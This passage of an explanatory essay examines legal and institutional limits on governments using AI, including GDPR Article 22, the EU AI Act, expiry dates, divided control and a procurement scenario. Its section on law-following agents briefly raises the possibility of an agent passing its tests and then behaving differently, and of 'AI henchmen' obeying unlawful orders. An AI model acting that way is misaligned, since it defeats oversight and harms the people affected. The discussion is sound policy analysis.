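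For governments, the most important exception to Article 22 of the GDPR is that EU or national law can authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. A national majority cannot repeal the article, but it can pass a law that lets a benefits agency make decisions by computer. The legal dispute would then be over whether that law's safeguards were suitable.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to evade. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a welfare agency could not escape Article 22 by having an official sign whatever its system recommends.

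It is hard to prove how strongly an official relied on the system. If caseworkers accept 98 of 100 recommendations, they may be deferring to the system, or it may have been right all 98 times. To tell which, an applicant would need to know how often caseworkers reject wrong recommendations. A further ruling in 2025 helps a little by giving people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. It also requires a company that claims trade secrets to show them to a regulator or court, which then decides what to disclose.

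Article 22 protects individuals, not companies, and it covers decisions about particular people. It would not stop an AI system from writing a tax law or dividing a national budget.

EU lawmakers can also weaken Article 22. The European Commission has proposed moving away from its general ban. AK Europa opposes the change, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticises it. An early compromise text among national governments appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The governments agreed their joint position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides adopt a new text.

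### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further than the GDPR for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in benefits, policing, migration and the courts. Its main rules for governments are these:

- **Human oversight.** Developers have to design the system so that people can understand its output, override it and stop it. The agency has to assign people with enough training and authority to do so.
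- **Impact assessment.** Before using most of these systems, a public body has to describe whom the system could harm and what it will do if that happens.
- **Explanation.** A person whom a decision seriously harms can ask what role the system played and what the main reasons were.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the oversight and assessment rules for such uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A public authority that starts using a system before the rules apply has until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless it significantly changes the system's design.

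The right to an explanation is not among the delayed provisions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them take effect in December 2027. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

The Act also leaves gaps that a government could use. Its high-risk list omits writing legislation and awarding public contracts. A developer can conclude that its system only prepares a human assessment and is therefore not high-risk, unless the system profiles people. Each country decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies. Since the July amendments, equality bodies and other rights watchdogs are more dependent on the national market supervisor, because they obtain a system's documentation through it.

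A national majority cannot repeal the Act. The delay shows how quickly a majority at EU level can postpone it.

### The Council of Europe and the United States

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Countries that ratify it have to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. Of the limits described here, this one addresses power concentration most directly. The convention also requires countries to give people enough information to contest decisions that significantly affect their rights.

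But the convention leaves each country to choose its own measures and has no court to enforce them. It exempts activities that protect national security, and a government can withdraw by giving notice. Its effect would therefore depend largely on national judges and on how much a government cares about its reputation abroad.

American federal rules are even easier to change. In an April 2025 memo, the White House budget office told agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, have people oversee it and offer those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, and an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement. The memo replaced one the Biden administration issued about a year earlier. A president can rewrite such rules without a vote in Congress, and people outside the government generally cannot sue to enforce them.

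Some states have passed laws instead. Since 2024, Connecticut has required its agencies to assess an AI system's impact before using it. Texas has banned its agencies from using AI for social scoring since January 2026 and required them to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. A governor alone cannot cancel such a law, but an ordinary majority in the legislature can repeal it.

### Safeguards in the design of an institution

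Legal rights mostly take effect after someone has suffered harm. A parliament that authorises an AI system can also build in limits that apply before or during its use.

An **expiry date** means that supporters have to win a vote to keep the system, whereas otherwise opponents would have to win one to end it. This gives a new parliament a chance to stop a system that the old one liked, but it does little against a government that keeps its majority. Renewal can also become routine. The US Congress created a foreign surveillance power known as Section 702 in 2008 with an expiry date, then renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

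An expiry date is credible only if the agency keeps enough trained staff to work without the system. Suppose an agency decides 1,000 claims a day and a trained caseworker can decide 20. It would need 50 caseworkers to replace the system. If it had kept only ten, the backlog would grow by 800 claims a day and reach 24,000 after 30 working days. Few politicians would vote to switch off the system if that would create such a backlog.

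Retained staff can also refuse unlawful orders, provided that they have legal protection and their refusal has a practical effect. Several officials objected to Robodebt, but ministers continued the scheme. Objections are more effective if the system needs an official's approval to pay or refuse a claim.

**Divided control** applies the same idea to the software. A ministry might propose a change to the system's instructions, an audit office test it and a parliamentary committee approve it. The system would accept only updates signed by all three. If each body had a 30 per cent chance of approving an unlawful change, and they judged independently, the chance of all three approving it would be 2.7 per cent (0.3³). If the same party leader chose all three, the chance could be close to 30 per cent. Giving the opposition control of one signature would therefore protect people more than adding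 a fourth body loyal to that leader.

Sania and colleagues found that systems run by a single executive authority, especially in the army and security services, often escape formal oversight. But dividing responsibility also has a danger, because each organisation that shares a system can say that another was responsible. A law could reduce this problem by naming one official who answers for every change, even if others have to approve it.

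**Published instructions and logs** let outsiders see what the system was told to do and what it did. They are especially useful for modern AI, whose mistakes may differ from case to case. An auditor with 50,000 records can check, for example, whether the system misreads payslips more often for people with two jobs. Another body has to store the logs so that the ministry cannot edit them. Some details, such as claimants' medical records, have to stay private.

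An independent audit needs access to the data, an auditor whom the ministry did not choose, a budget that the ministry cannot cut, and the power to suspend the system. Without that power, the auditor can only publish a report, which parliament may ignore.

Finally, a government could use **several suppliers**, as Bentham's Bulldog proposes, though this protects against the companies more than against the government that instructs them. Panagopoulou (2025) points out in *Artificial intelligence and democracy* that a few companies control almost every stage of AI development, so independent suppliers may be hard to find.

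An ordinary majority could repeal all of these safeguards. They are most valuable if parliament adopts them before anyone knows who will win the next election, and if removing them requires a public vote rather than a change to a software setting.

### AI systems that obey the law

AI systems that replace government officials could perhaps refuse unlawful orders, as those officials might have. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that governments use only "law-following" AI agents in sensitive roles. Such an agent would be loyal to the official who gives it orders, but only within the law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman", because it obeys the law only when breaking it might get that official into trouble.

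O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law should place duties directly on AI agents, without making them legal persons with rights of their own. They think programmers no longer need to translate legal rules into code, the approach earlier writers imagined, because current models can read statutes and court rulings and reason about them.

An imaginary prison case shows why suing people afterwards may not be enough. A prisoner needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to save his eyesight. After he insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. Under American law he can sue the warden, and the state would probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner could not sue the AI, because it is not a person. The medical staff would not be liable because the forged note deceived them, and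 in this example the state is immune, so he would have no one to sue.

O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that a legislature could close that gap by letting people sue the state for what its AI agents do. Because money would not restore the prisoner's sight, they want governments to test agents before using them in such roles and reject those that score too low. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that the tests should check whether agents obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

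Developers may not be able to build such agents reliably. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, objects that research on AI behaviour undermines the assumption that developers can make legal compliance last. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that current training methods offer no strong guarantee. An agent might pass its tests and then behave differently, or a ministry might retrain it after testing. Every update would need a new test, and someone other than the ministry would have to control which version was running.

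Even an agent that followed the law perfectly would restrain a president more than it would restrain a parliamentary majority. It would refuse to stop benefits for protesters if the law forbade this, but it would comply if parliament passed a law allowing it and the courts upheld that law. Since executive aggrandisement mostly happens through legal changes, such an agent might faithfully carry out much of it, whereas a human official can sometimes refuse an order that is legal but wrong.

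Under the proposal, a government would still have to change the law openly before acting. That takes time and alerts opponents, unlike a secret instruction to a henchman.

O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on the simpler alternative of banning AI agents from government, but they doubt it would work well. A ban would deprive citizens of better services. Governments may also need AI to supervise the systems that companies build, and a ban could leave a country behind its rivals that use AI in government.

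### Reviewers who approve everything

Many of these limits rely on a person checking what the AI system proposes. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He also argued that the policies make things worse by letting an agency cite human review to defend a faulty system and then blame the reviewer for the system's errors.

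The 20-second checks on Lavender's targets fit this criticism. But Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in their experiments, so reviewers may fail mainly because they have too little time and authority. An agency could choose to give them more of both.

Green proposed shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the use is appropriate and that evidence supports the kind of human oversight it plans. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

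The agency could produce such evidence by planting recommendations it knows to be wrong among the real ones. It could honestly present the reviewers as a safeguard if they caught 90 out of 100, but not if they caught 12. The test would have to continue after the launch, because reviewers who catch most errors in the first month may stop looking by the twelfth month.

### The cost of limits that hold

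Limits that can stop a dangerous majority can also stop a legitimate one. If a constitutional change requires two thirds of the votes, 34 members out of 100 can block it, whatever their motives. Voters tired of corrupt permit offices may elect a government to automate the offices, and judges or officials who profit from the old system may then prevent it. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in 2006 that, in a reasonably well-functioning democracy, letting judges strike down legislation denies citizens an equal say on questions on which they reasonably disagree.

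This objection is strong against a constitutional ban on AI in government, which would bind people not yet born, but weaker against rules that keep decisions reversible. A majority that hands power to a system nobody can switch off also takes away the next majority's choice. It therefore makes sense to let an ordinary majority adopt or abandon an AI system, and to require a larger majority only for removing elections, access to the courts or the means of switching the system off.

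Delay also costs money. If a system would save €2 million a month, a six-month review costs €12 million in lost savings. The review would be worth it if it had more than a 2.4 per cent chance of preventing a €500 million mistake. The same review would be a waste for a booking system that can do little damage.

A pause before a large change is useful because it gives opponents time to read it. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) describes four workshops in European cities that added "meaningful frictions" to an AI tool, such as interruptions that led participants to question the tool's assumptions. The workshops were small experiments in public discussion and did not test government decisions. Governments can limit the harm from delay by requiring a pause only when a system's powers are expanded, so that officials can still suspend them quickly.

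### A majority that wants AI to award every public contract

Suppose a party in an EU country wins 54 per cent of the seats after promising to end corruption in public procurement. It proposes a law under which an AI system scores every bid and a minister has to sign the contract with the winner. The state awards 1,000 contracts a month. The party may be sincere, or it may plan to adjust the scoring so that its friends win.

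| Limit | Can the majority repeal it? | Who can invoke it? | Does it depend on the government? | How fast is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional rules on official power | No, if an amendment needs two thirds | Often opposition members or other courts | Partly, if the government can influence who becomes a judge | Months or years |
| GDPR Article 22 | No | People who bid in their own name, but not companies | Partly, through national regulators and courts | Usually months |
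| EU AI Act's high-risk rules | No | Probably nobody, as contract awards are not on the list | – | – |
| EU procurement law | No | Losing bidders and the European Commission | Partly, through national review bodies | Days, if a bidder acts before the contract is signed |
| Expiry date, logs and divided control in national law | Yes | Whoever the law names, such as auditors or the opposition | Yes, unless others control part of the system | At once, if the system cannot run without approval |

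The constitutional challenge would probably be slow and might fail. The government could argue, as Albania's in effect did, that a minister still makes the decision. If the court took 13 months to rule, about the time between Diella's appointment and the judgment, the state would already have signed 13,000 contracts.

Procurement law offers the best protection, though it has nothing to do with AI. For contracts above certain values, EU rules require an authority to tell losing bidders why they lost and then wait at least ten days before signing. If a bidder challenges the award in that time, the authority cannot sign until a review body has ruled on the challenge or on whether to suspend the award. If an AI system scored the bids, the score alone would be a poor reason, so the authority would have to disclose enough about the scoring for the bidder to dispute it.

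This protection depends on a losing bidder who is willing to complain. The European Court of Auditors found that around 42 per cent of procurement procedures in the EU had only one bidder in 2021. At that rate, about 420 of the 1,000 contracts each month would have no losing bidder. Threats can silence losing bidders in other cases, as prosecutors suspect happened in Albania. Taxpayers who pay too much for a bridge usually cannot bring a case.

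National safeguards could cover some of those contracts. The opposition might accept AI scoring if the ministry publishes the criteria and their weights before each tender, an auditor chosen by the opposition can rerun the scoring for any award, and the law expires after two years. The auditor could then examine the 420 contracts that nobody contests. Enough procurement officers would have to stay in their jobs to take over the scoring if parliament let the law lapse.

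A sincere government would lose little by agreeing to the conditions, since recalculating honest awards would confirm them. A government that wanted to favour its friends could refuse, or agree and later repeal the conditions with its 54 per cent majority. To repeal them, it would have to vote in public to stop an auditor from checking its contracts, after winning an election on a promise to end corruption.
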